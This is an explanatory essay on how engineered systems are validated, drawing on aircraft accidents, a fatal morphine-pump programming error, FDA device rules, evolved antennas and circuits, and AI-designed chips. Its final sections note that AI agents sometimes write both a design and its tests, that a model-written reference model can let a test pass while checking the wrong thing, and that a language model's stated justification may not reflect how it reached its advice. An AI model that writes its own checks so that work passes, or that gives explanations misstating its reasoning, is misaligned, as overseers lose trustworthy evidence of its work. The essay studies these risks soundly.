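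Careful, knowledgeable readers can find problems in a specification or manual. At Warsaw, someone who knew about wet runways might have noticed that the two ways of unlocking the spoilers could fail together, because both depend on the tyres pressing firmly on the ground. After the accident, the computer scientist Ladkin rewrote the A320 operating manual's description of the brakes in a formal notation, which helped to identify ambiguities and gaps. But the crash prompted Ladkin's analysis, and readers without such a prompt may interpret a document too charitably. Jackson argues that when a document leaves its terms loose, readers tend to adjust the meaning of the words in a doubtful statement until it is true. If "on the ground" appears beside a rule about shock absorbers, they may take it to mean that the shock absorbers have compressed.

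The reply is fair, but it doesn't establish much about design comprehension. In the Warsaw case, a reader needed to understand the specification, which contained the rule, and the environment, including the water on the runway. The argument doesn't depend on how the A320's computers carried out the rule.

Predicting what pilots would face when a faulty sensor triggered MCAS required knowledge of the aircraft's inner workings. The same sensor also fed the stall warning and the airspeed and altitude readings, so one fault would set off several alarms at once. Boeing told the NTSB that its tests had looked at the pilots' response regardless of the underlying cause, so the tests left out most of what made the situation confusing.

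Even so, the engineers could have discovered the alarms without predicting them, by feeding a false sensor reading into a simulator that reproduced the whole aircraft. To plan that test, they would have needed a list of the sensors and the ways each one can fail, which is much less than an explanation of how those failures lead to alarms. They would also have needed a simulator that matched the aircraft's wiring and software, and someone would have had to check that it did.

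Understanding the design might well have led somebody to the right test sooner. The two accidents show that such understanding isn't sufficient for validation, but they can't show that it is unnecessary, because at least some people understood each system.

### The Overarching Properties

The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that meeting every regulation and standard does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe. Researchers at the FAA and NASA, working with industry, had already been trying to state what all the detailed objectives are for. They arrived at three "Overarching Properties", which Michael Holloway of NASA explained in *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (2019). Instead of following a fixed list of objectives, a manufacturer would argue, by whatever means it could justify, that its system has all three:

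- Intent: the behaviour that the engineers have defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want.
- Correctness: the system does what the engineers have defined, in the operating conditions they can foresee.
- Innocuity: anything in the system that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Intent corresponds to requirements validation and correctness to verification. Both the A320's locks and MCAS fell short on intent. Neither seems to have failed on innocuity, because the engineers had specified the harmful behaviour, such as MCAS acting again after five seconds.

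Innocuity deals with cases like the door that responds to radio signals. It allows extra functions as long as they do no harm, so it is more lenient than a ban on code without a requirement. This is useful to a manufacturer that buys an operating system with hundreds of features its aircraft will never use. But the engineers have to find the extra functions and work out what they could do, usually by reading the program. A design produced by a computer search or by machine learning, for which aviation needs separate rules, may have no parts that correspond to particular requirements, which would make it hard to say which parts are extra.

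Because the Overarching Properties do not prescribe a method, engineers could try to show innocuity without reading the design. They might fit the hospital door with a mechanical governor that stops it from closing faster than a walking pace. The hidden response to radio signals would then be harmless, even if nobody found it. But they would first have to think of closing speed as a danger, and the door's specification does not mention it.

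## Medical devices and the duty to test a design on its users

Boeing tested its assumptions about pilots in a simulator but left out the faulty sensor that would have made the test realistic. Medical device manufacturers have to make similar assumptions about nurses and patients. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires most of these manufacturers to validate a design under real or simulated conditions of use before they release it.

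### From design controls to ISO 13485

The FDA has had rules for manufacturing devices since 1978, but it had no authority to add rules for designing them until Congress granted it in 1990. Congress did so because faulty design had caused a significant share of recalls, as the FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) explains. Tartal's FDA training slides, *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, cite a finding that adequate control of design might have prevented 44% of voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. The new design rules, called "design controls", took effect in June 1997.

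Section 820.30 of the rules, as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), made verification and validation separate duties. To verify a design, the manufacturer had to confirm that "the design output meets the design input requirements". The inputs are what the device has to do, and the outputs are the drawings, programs and other results of the design work. To validate the design, the manufacturer had to ensure that devices "conform to defined user needs and intended uses". Validation had to include "testing of production units under actual or simulated use conditions". For a drug pump, simulated use might mean a mock ward, a working nurse and a jug in place of the patient. The rule required production units or their equivalents, presumably because a hand-built prototype may have a clearer screen or a stiffer button than the pump hospitals receive.

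A new version of the rules came into force on 2 February 2026. According to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026), it adopts ISO 13485, an international standard for how device manufacturers manage quality, along with the definitions in ISO 9000, a more general standard. The FDA judged ISO 13485's requirements to be "substantially similar" to its own, so the main benefit is that companies selling in several countries no longer have to satisfy two sets of rules. The new version also specifically requires manufacturers to manage risk.

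The definition of validation has changed more than the duties have. Under the old rules, as quoted in FDA training slides, design validation meant establishing that "device specifications conform with user needs and intended use(s)". The law firm King & Spalding reports that the agency replaced its own definition with the international terms. ISO 9000, which the International Electrotechnical Commission follows in its online vocabulary, defines validation as confirmation that "the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". According to a note, the conditions of use can be real or simulated.

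Under the old definition, the specification itself was open to question. A careless reader of the new one might take the requirements as given and only check the device against them, which is how IEEE's older definition turned validation into verification. The words "for a specific intended use" give some protection against this, as does the list of design inputs in ISO 13485, which includes usability in Tartal's paraphrase. The standard also requires manufacturers to validate representative products before release, following a written plan with acceptance criteria, so they have to decide in advance what counts as a failure.

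Tartal illustrates the rules with a device that has to be "portable". The company specifies a weight of 3 lb, give or take 1 lb, and the device weighs 3.2 lb. During a review, the team realises that lifeguards and the Coast Guard will carry the device with their other equipment, so it adds a requirement that the device fit into a standard emergency bag. Engineers verify this requirement by packing a bag. To validate it, they put production units in the bags of Coast Guard crews at several locations, and the crews report that the extra weight is negligible. Weighing the device could not have shown this, because 3 lb may be a lot to somebody already carrying a full bag.

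### What the FDA asks of software

The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) is older than the new regulation, but the agency still publishes it, with a preface that refers manufacturers to the current rules. It defines software validation as confirming with objective evidence that "software specifications conform to user needs and intended uses" and that the software can consistently fulfil the requirements assigned to it. The first part is requirements validation, and the second is close to verification.

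The FDA points out that most software is too complex to test exhaustively, so it recommends combining tests with inspections, analyses and a controlled development process. It also acknowledges that even short programs can be "very complex and difficult to fully understand". Its remedy is tighter control of software development, and it does not require any one person to understand the whole program.

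The FDA attributed 242 of the 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software failures, and in 192 of those a change made after the product's release had introduced the fault. The agency therefore asks manufacturers to analyse how each change, however small, might affect the rest of the program. Someone who knows how the parts fit together can identify which ones a change could affect. If nobody knows, the safest course is to repeat all the tests, though they may miss a new fault they weren't designed to find.

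### The painkiller pump

A patient-controlled analgesia pump lets patients in pain give themselves a dose of a drug by pressing a button. A nurse loads a cassette of the drug and enters four numbers: the concentration of the solution, the dose for each press, the shortest time between doses and the most the patient may receive in four hours. The Abbott Lifecare 4100 PCA Plus II, a widely used pump of this kind, relied on the nurse for the concentration. It worked out how much liquid to deliver from that entry:

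volume = dose ordered ÷ concentration entered

The patient therefore received

actual dose = dose ordered × (true concentration ÷ concentration entered).

In one hospital, a doctor ordered morphine from such a pump for a 19-year-old woman who had just had a Caesarean section. Each press was to give 2 mg, with at least six minutes between doses and no more than 30 mg in four hours. The hospital normally stocked cassettes of 1 mg and 5 mg per millilitre. No 1 mg cassette was available, so the nurse used a 5 mg one, but the pump was apparently set for 1 mg per millilitre. With that setting, each press delivered 2 ml, which contained 10 mg of morphine, and the four-hour limit would have allowed 150 mg.

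A second nurse confirmed that the dose, interval and limit on the pump matched the order. She did not check the concentration, and she had no key to open the pump and look at the cassette. Later a nurse noted that the patient had received 20 mg, but the true amount was probably about 100 mg. The patient died seven and a half hours after the pump was started.

The wrong setting is an inference, because the hospital kept the pump in service and investigators had no record of what it had delivered. They also could not rule out tampering, and the solution left in the cassette measured 3.8 mg per millilitre, not 5. Still, a wrong setting accounts for the fivefold gap between the amount displayed and the amount that had probably left the cassette. Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, since the nurse who programmed the pump had done so at least 50 times a year since 1996 without problems.

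### Why the pump would have passed a test

Tests on 75 of the hospital's 76 pumps of this model found no hardware or software fault that could have caused an overdose. Nobody could find the other pump. This result is to be expected, because a technician knows the drug's concentration and enters it correctly every time. If the technician loads a cassette of 1 mg per millilitre, enters 1 and asks for 2 mg, the pump will deliver 2 ml. With the stronger cassette and an entry of 5, it will deliver 0.4 ml. Both volumes contain the requested 2 mg, so the pump passes.

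In Jackson's terms, the need R is that patients receive no more than the doctor ordered. The specification S includes the rule for calculating the volume. R follows from S only if an environment assumption E holds, which is that the concentration entered matches the concentration in the cassette. Like the assumptions behind MCAS, E is about what people will do, so verification could not test it.

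The pump's procedure for entering the drug concentration made mistakes more likely. With the factory settings, it offered morphine at 1 mg per millilitre first, then morphine at 5 and at 0.5, and then another opioid at 10. A nurse who accepted the first value without thinking when using the 5 mg per millilitre morphine cassette would give five times the intended dose. In another configuration, the first value was 0.1 mg per millilitre, and in at least one case someone accepted it when the true value was 1. A low starting value is dangerous, even though it looks cautious, because the pump delivers more liquid when the entered concentration is lower.

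Vicente (2000), an engineer at the University of Toronto, pointed out this counterintuitive relationship in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF). He argued that the US government should regulate human factors engineering (designing equipment to suit how people perceive and act) in medicine, as it does in nuclear power and aviation. A reply in the same issue (APSF, 2000) objected that designing away the error was "an almost impossible task" because the user still has to enter the right value, whatever value the pump offers first.

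The reply is correct that no starting value can prevent every mistake, but the starting value affects whether a mistake gives the patient too much drug or too little. If the pump offered the highest concentration first, an inattentive nurse would usually give too little morphine, and a patient in pain is likely to complain. Laboratory research published the year after the exchange also suggested that a redesigned programming screen could nearly eliminate these errors, so the task was probably not impossible.

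### How many patients died

Researchers searched the FDA's database of device problems and the published literature and found between five and eight deaths from user error with this pump, all involving the concentration setting. The exact number is uncertain because some of the anonymous reports may describe the same deaths.

Hospitals report only a fraction of such events. Earlier studies had put the fraction between 1.2% and 7.7%, so the researchers divided the lowest count by the highest rate and the highest count by the lowest rate:

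5 ÷ 0.077 ≈ 65 deaths, and 8 ÷ 0.012 ≈ 667 deaths.

The manufacturer said that 22 million patients had used the pump since 1988. Based on that figure, each patient's risk of dying from a programming error was between 1 in 338,800 and 1 in 33,000.

These figures are rough. It seems plausible that hospitals report deaths more reliably than lesser harms, in which case the true number is nearer the bottom of the range or below it. On the other hand, the FDA's reports came from the United States, while the 22 million patients may have included people in other countries. Even at the low estimate, the fault was serious, yet almost every user would have gone years without seeing it.

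Abbott introduced the pump nine years before the design controls took effect, so its original design did not have to meet them. A manufacturer that launched the same pump today would have to validate it for its intended use, which includes use by hurried nurses who are unfamiliar with the cassette.

### What fifteen users can show

In human-factors validation, the manufacturer watches representative users carry out realistic tasks with the finished product, especially tasks in which a mistake could hurt someone. The observers record errors and near misses without helping, then ask the participants what they were thinking. Nurses and patients would need separate trials because they use different parts of the pump and make different mistakes.

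Suppose that a manufacturer recruits 15 nurses, and that a fraction *p* of all nurses would enter the wrong concentration in the situation it has staged. The chance that any one nurse gets it right is 1 − *p*. If the nurses work independently, the chance that all *n* of them get it right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that the observers see at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a mistake that one nurse in ten would make, this is 1 − 0.9^15, or about 79%. The table gives the chance for other cases:

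| Share of users who would make the mistake | 5 users | 15 users | 30 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 79% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 96% |
| 20% | 67% | 96% | over 99% |

A trial of this size is good at finding common mistakes and poor at finding rare ones. The same formula shows how little a clean result proves. If all 15 nurses succeed, the highest error rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that satisfies

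(1 − *p*)^15 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.18.

Even if 18% of nurses would make the mistake, a test of 15 nurses would have a 5% chance of showing no errors. To rule out an error rate of 1% or more with the same confidence, the manufacturer would need to test 299 nurses and see no errors. Showing that a device will rarely fail over years of operation takes far more testing still.

No trial of this kind could have measured the pump's death rate. At 1 death in 33,000 patients, the chance of a death among 15 patients is about 1 in 2,200. But observers in a trial count wrong entries, which are much more common than deaths, and they can stage the situations in which wrong entries are most likely. A nurse who makes the mistake once in 200 ordinary shifts might make it one time in five when the usual cassette is missing. If so, at least one of 15 nurses would almost certainly make it in the trial.

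The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks. If the manufacturer gives all 15 nurses the weaker cassette, and the pump shows 1 mg per millilitre as the first option, then accepting that option is correct, and even nurses who never looked at the label pass. To find out whether nurses check the label, somebody has to think of running the trial with the stronger cassette.

Ideally, the nurses know no more about how the pump works inside than other nurses do, because an engineer would not be a representative user. The people who analyse the risks and choose the tasks need to know more. For this fault, they had to know that hospitals stock more than one concentration and sometimes run out, and that the pump divides by whatever number the nurse enters. They could know both without understanding the design, because the first is a fact about the environment and the second is in the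 specification.

An unintended function, such as the hospital door's hidden response to radio signals, would be harder to foresee. If a pump's program reset the concentration whenever someone changed the battery, analysts who had not read the program might include a battery change in the trial only as a matter of routine.

### Software that clinicians can check for themselves

The device rules described so far ask for evidence that a product works for its users. US law makes understanding decisive in one place, a provision of the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 about software that advises clinicians. Such software does not count as a medical device if it meets four criteria, and it then escapes device regulation altogether. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, sets out how it interprets them:

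1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace of a heartbeat.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to health care professionals, not to patients, and does not replace their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

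Under the fourth criterion, the clinician who will use the advice, who could be a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, must be able to understand the basis for it. The FDA recommends telling clinicians, in plain language, what information the software uses, how its developers built and validated it, what data they relied on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out anything missing from the patient's record.

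One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatment options for a patient with kidney failure. It identifies the practice guidelines it follows and describes how the patient's data match their criteria. A doctor with time to read the guidelines can then judge whether the suggestions are sound.

This is a much weaker demand than design comprehension. The program may be complex and its details a trade secret. A summary of the general approach can be enough, and the FDA mentions "AI/ML techniques" as one such approach. The FDA comes closest to asking about inner workings when it says that understanding "how the logic was applied for the patient" will help clinicians.

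Software built on a large language model can qualify too. An official said at a public briefing in March that such software may meet the fourth criterion if it sufficiently enables a clinician to review the basis for its advice (transcript, FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). A language model's justification might not reflect how it arrived at its advice, but a doctor can still compare the justification with the guideline and the patient's record. It is harder to notice a treatment or a test result that the model has left out.

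Reviewing the basis also takes time. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the criterion, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which worsens when people have to act fast. The agency does not intend to regulate certain software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking history and similar facts, but if the same software predicted an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA would treat it as a device under its oversight. Officials said at the FDA briefing that not every prediction about the next 24 hours fails the criterion, because it depends on whether the clinician has enough time to consider the basis.

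Software that fails the criterion of clinician understanding isn't exempt from the device rules, but it can still be sold if its manufacturer meets them, including the requirement for validation. An alarm that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is one such device. Once the manufacturer has complied, a hospital may use the alarm even though no nurse has time to study the reasons for its alerts, much as doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody knows.

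The FDA says developers may in some cases need usability testing to check whether clinicians really can review the basis for the advice, but officials at the briefing had no specific recommendations about what the tests should contain. A developer could mix some bad advice in with the good and count how many doctors reject it. By the same arithmetic as for the pump, even if all 15 doctors in a test caught the error, up to 18% of doctors might still miss it.

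## Hardware found by automated search: an antenna, a circuit and AI-designed chips

Unlike some drugs, machines have usually come with an explanation of how they work, because engineers designed them. A design that a computer finds by trial and error doesn't come with one.

An evolutionary search starts with a set of candidate designs, often random ones. A program scores each candidate, keeps the best, and makes new candidates by altering them at random or combining parts of two. It repeats this process, sometimes for thousands of generations. The program doesn't need a theory of why a candidate scores well. Because the program keeps only candidates that score well, the scoring rule is in effect the specification. The conditions in which the program scores them become environment assumptions, whether or not anyone writes them down.

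### The ST5 antenna

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission consisted of three small satellites, each about half a metre across and weighing 25 kg with fuel, which were to spend three months measuring how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic surroundings. Each satellite needed two antennas, one on top and one underneath. A contractor had designed a conventional antenna for the job, a helix of four wires. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved an alternative to meet these requirements:

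- The gain, which is the strength of the signal in a given direction, had to be at least 0 dBic at every angle between 40 and 80 degrees from straight up, all the way round. An antenna at 0 dBic does as well as an ideal one that radiates equally in all directions.
- The voltage standing wave ratio, a measure of how much power bounces back at the point where the antenna meets its cable, had to be under 1.2 at the transmitting frequency and under 1.5 at the receiving frequency. These limits correspond to losing about 0.8% and 4% of the power.
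- The antenna had to weigh less than 165 g and fit in a cylinder about 15 cm high and 15 cm across.

Each candidate was a short list of building instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" or "turn by this angle". The program followed the instructions to draw one arm, then added three copies of it at right angles to make a complete antenna. A simulator calculated the gain and the reflected power, and the program combined the results into a score, with lower scores being better:

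score = reflection penalty × gain error × penalty for directions with too little gain

The best antenna met the requirements, but while it was being tested for flight, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The gain now also had to be at least −5 dBic, or about a third of the ideal antenna's, at angles between 0 and 40 degrees from straight up. The first antenna still met its original specification, but that specification no longer suited the mission.

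Evolving more antennas with four identical arms could not have solved the problem, because the signals from opposite arms cancel directly above the antenna, leaving no signal there. The team therefore switched to a single arm. It also ruled out branching wires, which had been hard to build accurately, and rewarded designs with even coverage all the way round, because the satellites would be spinning about 40 times a minute.

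The new scoring rule aimed higher than the requirements. For angles up to 80 degrees, the penalty for a gain of *g* dBic was

- 0 if *g* was 2 or more
- 2 − *g* if *g* was between 0 and 2
- 2 − 3*g* if *g* was below 0.

A gain of 1 dBic therefore received a penalty of one point, and a gain of −1 dBic received a penalty of five. The program then multiplied each penalty by a weight, which was roughly ten times as large between 40 and 80 degrees as at angles closer to straight up. The mission needed a gain of 0 dBic, so aiming for 2 left some room for a real antenna to perform slightly worse than the simulated one.

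The team took less than a month to change the software and evolve the second antenna. Engineers then measured it at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in a chamber whose walls absorb radio waves, and confirmed that it met the requirements. The team also compared pairs of antennas on a mock-up of the satellite. Efficiency was 38% with two of the contractor's antennas, 80% with one of each kind, and 93% with two evolved antennas. The evolved antenna took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the contractor's.

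The satellites launched on 22 March 2006, carrying the first computer-evolved hardware sent into space. The antenna looked like a badly bent paper clip, and Linden and colleagues thought an expert designer would probably not have come up with it. Probably no one could have given a reason for each bend. But the engineers knew from the symmetry of a four-armed antenna that it would have a blind spot overhead. Measurements in the chamber would also have revealed the blind spot, but only after someone had built the antenna.

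### Thompson's tone detector

The ST5 team scored its candidates in a simulator, but Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, scored his on a real chip (*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, 1996). He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange by loading new settings into its memory. Thompson limited the search to a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's 4,096 cells. Each cell could carry out a simple logical operation and pass signals to its four neighbours.

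The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the waves would have made this easy, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. A single cell reacts in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the 10 kHz tone lasts at least 20,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

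Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the 100 cells, and each generation had 50 candidates. The equipment loaded a candidate onto the chip, fed it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored it on the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best circuit in the first generation gave 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one more or less copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect apart from rare spikes, which disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks.

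Thompson tested which cells mattered by fixing their outputs at constant values, one after another, and keeping each change that did no harm. This left 32 cells that he could not fix without making the circuit worse. Some of them had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing one of these made the circuit much worse. He suggested that they might be affecting their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The chip's makers had intended the cells for digital logic, where such effects do not matter.

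The circuit also depended on its surroundings. During the search, the chip's temperature had stayed within 5 degrees of 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C, the output for the higher tone became unsteady, and when he cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for the lower tone did. When he moved the circuit to a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another candidate from the final generation did almost perfectly in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. In later tests, the circuit also did worse on another chip of the same model.

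Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) had worse results in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, when they evolved an oscillator on a modern FPGA and copied it to three others of the same model. It produced nothing on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency enormously before the output failed, although the circuit recovered when it cooled. A simple oscillator that the researchers designed by hand ran on all four chips, which showed that they were not faulty, but its frequency differed between them by up to 6%. A conventional digital design can tolerate that much variation, but the evolved circuit depended on the details of one chip.

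### What later analysis explained

Researchers later explained much of how Thompson's circuit works. Its input is a square wave, which alternates between high and low. They found that whenever the input was high, the circuit's feedback loops shut down within 20 billionths of a second and every cell they could observe stayed still. Yet within 200 billionths of a second of the input going low again, the output settled at the correct level for the length of the pulse that had just ended, so something in the chip had been timing the pulse while the circuit appeared inactive.

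They never found out what it was. They ruled out both stray pulses circulating in the loops and the chip warming itself up, and their best guess was a small electrical charge slowly building up or draining away somewhere in the silicon. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips would work. They did explain the unconnected cells, which lay beside the paths of timing-critical signals and slightly altered the signals' delay.

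A circuit with feedback can work for a long time and then permanently change its behaviour, which a test lasting a few seconds would almost certainly miss. The researchers could tell that such a change was very unlikely in Thompson's circuit, even without knowing how it kept time, because its logic returned to the same state every time the input went high.

### Why the antenna was safe to use

Both designs had shapes that no engineer would have drawn, and the people who accepted the antenna probably could not explain its bends any better than Thompson could explain his circuit's unconnected cells. The difference between the two designs was how much people knew about the conditions in which each would be used.

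The antenna had to work under only a few conditions: at two frequencies, across a range of angles, and mounted on the body of a spinning satellite. The orbit determined the angles, so the scoring rule changed when the orbit did. Engineers could measure the finished antenna under all of these conditions.

Thompson's scoring rule covered only the two tones. It left out the assumptions that the circuit would run on one corner of one chip and at between 26 and 36°C. Those conditions held in every test, so a candidate could depend on them without losing any score. Thompson remarked that nobody could reasonably expect the circuit to work outside the temperatures in which it had evolved. This is fair for an experiment, but a product with such temperature limits would need them on its label, and a manufacturer could not sell a design that worked on only one chip.

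He proposed including the missing conditions in the score. He planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages. According to Whitley and colleagues, he later built such equipment and called it the Evolvatron. The ST5 team similarly added the new angles to its scoring rule.

Engineers can safely ignore how a particular design works only if they know enough about that kind of device to choose which conditions to measure. The antenna was unusually easy to measure. It responds to a signal in the same way whatever came before, and doubling the input doubles the output. Measurements at enough frequencies and angles therefore describe nearly everything it can do as an antenna. Engineers know this about bent wires in general, so they don't have to understand any particular one. Nobody had such knowledge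 about 100 logic cells connected in loops without a clock, so nobody could have listed every condition to test. Thompson thought of temperature and position, but he might have missed others, such as a nearby radio transmitter.

### Chips designed by AI

A group at Princeton University designed wireless chips in much the same way as the ST5 antenna was designed. These chips combine ordinary electronic circuits with metal structures that guide radio waves, such as antennas, filters and devices that split a signal in two. *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips* describes how Karahan, Liu, Gupta and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how a metal structure would affect a signal, and used an evolutionary algorithm to generate and test variations. They had a handful of the designs manufactured, and those chips worked.

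The resulting designs look like random patterns. The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* quotes the lead researcher, Kaushik Sengupta: "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) announced a $10 million project, led by Sengupta with government and industry partners, to automate the design of such chips.

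Sengupta's remark is less alarming than it sounds, because the strange-looking parts are mostly passive metal, like the antenna. An engineer can send a signal into each connection of such a structure, measure what comes out of the others, and compare the result with the requirement. The new risk is that the neural network might make wrong predictions about some structures, and the search would favour any that the network wrongly predicted to be good. Manufacturing and measuring a few designs is a good way to find such errors.

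Other researchers apply evolutionary search to chip-layout software, which decides where each part of a circuit goes and how the wires run. Their results carry over from one design to another much better than Thompson's did. In *VPR-Evolve* (2026), AI agents rewrote the layout software for FPGAs, improving it on one circuit at a time, and the researchers then tried each new version on the other circuits. Of the 19 completed trials, 17 gave a better result than the standard software.

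*GoalEvolve* (2026) describes a similar search on OpenROAD, a layout program for other kinds of chips. In five designs, the evolved software cut the power leaked by idle circuits by 41% and the power used in switching by 15%, compared with running the ordinary software repeatedly for a similar time. A version evolved on an encryption circuit also worked well on most of the other designs tested, although evolving the software for each design still helped.

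A likely reason these results transfer is that the search changes a program, which then works with a standard model of the chip. The search cannot exploit the peculiarities of an individual chip because the model does not contain them.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works on program code too. A language model proposes changes, automatic tests score them, and the best versions are changed further. Google tried it on an arithmetic circuit in its AI chips that engineers had already optimised heavily, and it found a rewrite that removed some unnecessary bits. The chip's designers checked that the new version was correct, and Google included it in a forthcoming chip. The gain was modest, since Google's ordinary design tools found the same saving at a later stage. But because a correct version of the circuit already existed, the new design could be checked against it, which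 was not an option for Thompson.

### Equivalence checking

Suppose that engineers have validated a circuit and a machine proposes a replacement. Equivalence checking is a way to prove that the two give the same outputs for every possible input. The checking program connects both circuits, on paper, to the same inputs and adds a comparison that gives 1 if any of their outputs differ. If the old circuit computes *f* and the new one computes *g*, the program looks for an input *x* such that

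*f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*).

If the program proves that no input makes the two circuits give different outputs, the circuits are equivalent. If it finds such an input, the engineers have an example of the error. For circuits that store information, the program usually pairs the storage elements of the two versions, then compares the logic between storage elements in one version with the corresponding logic in the other.

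A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, so testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A checking program analyzes whole groups of inputs at once, but multipliers are among the hardest circuits for it, and it may run for a long time without reaching an answer.

A smaller multiplier shows how removing bits can be safe. Multiplying two 4-bit numbers, each between 0 and 15, can give up to 225, which needs eight output bits. But if the circuit only ever receives decimal digits, the largest result is 9 × 9 = 81, which fits in seven. The eighth bit is always 0, so a machine could remove it. The checker will accept this change only if the engineers specify that the inputs never exceed 9. Otherwise it will find a counterexample such as 12 × 12 = 144. The proof therefore depends on this limit, which is an environment assumption. If another team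 later reuses the circuit for numbers up to 15, the proof will still be valid, but the circuit will give some wrong answers.

When the assumptions do hold, the old circuit's validation can also apply to the new one. The new circuit would have given the same outputs in any trial users ran with the old one, so the trials don't need to be repeated to check those outputs. This argument works even if nobody understands the new circuit. It also covers unintended functions that would appear in the outputs, since a hidden response to some rare input would count as a difference unless the old circuit had it too.

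The new circuit also has the old one's faults. A circuit exactly equivalent to the A320's spoiler logic would have kept the spoilers locked for just as long at Warsaw.

Equivalence checking also covers only the logic. Two equivalent circuits may differ in these ways:

- **Timing:** the new circuit may give the right answer too late for the next part of the chip to use it.
- **Power:** it may run hotter or drain a battery faster.
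- **Side effects:** it may interfere electrically with its neighbours, or its power consumption may reveal a secret key that it is processing.

If a manufacturer replaced the chip in a painkiller pump with an equivalent one that used more power, it would need to validate the battery life again, but not the dose calculations. Nurses might have tried the old pump on a two-hour transfer between hospitals, and the new pump's battery might run out halfway.

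Chip designers have other tools for some of these properties. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Academia x Industry*, point out that timing analysis gives a clear pass or fail on whether a chip meets its timing limits, and design rule checks give one on whether a factory can make it. They suggest using all these checks to score the work of AI agents. Requirements validation is still needed to make sure the limits are correct.

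Equivalence checking can fail when the logic leaves out something that affects how the hardware behaves, as it did in Thompson's circuit. A checker would have approved a version without his unconnected cells, because no wire led from them to the output, but that version would have worked worse on the real chip. Equivalence checking is reliable for ordinary digital chips because their designers follow rules that make the logic an accurate description of the hardware. In most chips, for example, a clock gives every signal time to settle before the next step begins. Thompson removed those rules so that the search could use everything the silicon could do.

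### When there is no earlier design to compare

A chip with a new function has no validated predecessor, so engineers need another way to specify what its outputs should be. They often write a reference model, a simpler program that computes the expected answers. When a language model also writes the reference model, its mistakes can go unnoticed. Goli, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *AgentDV* that a wrong reference model can let a test pass while checking for the wrong thing.

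Their own system, AgentDV, uses a language model to write tests for chip designs. Software controls a chip through small stores called registers, and most chips have a list that gives each register's address, its starting value and what may change it. The system works out the expected register values directly from this list, so the language model does not have to guess them. AgentDV then runs the tests, measures which parts of the design they reached, and has the language model write new tests for the parts they missed.

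With the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, an average of 81% of the tests passed, and the tests ran 75% of the lines in the designs. The cost was about 11 cents per design. These figures are weak evidence of how many faults the tests would catch. Goli and colleagues measured the pass rate on designs they took to be correct, so a high rate means the tests raise few false alarms, but a test that checked nothing would also pass. Counting how many deliberately inserted faults the tests found would be a better measure. The tests would also have missed any fault in the quarter of the lines that never ran. The register list could also be wrong, in which case AgentDV would check the chip against the wrong values.

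### When reviewers recognise nothing

Chip companies also rely on experienced engineers to review designs. These engineers work out why the designer made each choice and compare the design with arrangements that have worked before. Lee and colleagues at Meta, New York University and Stanford argued in September 2026 that such review fails when an AI agent produces a correct design that follows no recognisable pattern. If the agent's score depends only on correct outputs, speed, power and size, nothing pushes it towards designs that people can read. The researchers also see a benefit, because an agent that isn't limited to readable designs might find circuits that no engineer would have thought of.

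They propose two main remedies. The first is for designers to get better at checking behaviour, with thorough tests that look for new kinds of failure. The second is for designers to provide summaries that explain unfamiliar patterns and justify the agent's decisions. Other advice in the paper supports these two:

- Divide the work into small steps, so that people can check and explain each one.
- Keep the design separate from its tests. The researchers have seen many cases of AI generating both, against long-standing practice.
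- Write down what experienced engineers know but have never recorded, such as why a particular timing rule has an exception, since an AI agent cannot follow a rule that nobody has told it.
- Make engineers do the hard parts of chip design by hand at least once, so that they can judge whether an agent's solution is trustworthy.

The paper is based on experience and opinion, and contains no measurement of how often reviewers miss faults in unfamiliar designs. The concern is still reasonable, because a company can update faulty software but can't easily fix a chip after manufacturing it. The researchers report that some designers already cannot explain why an AI-generated solution works, which they say usually falls short of the standard required for chips.

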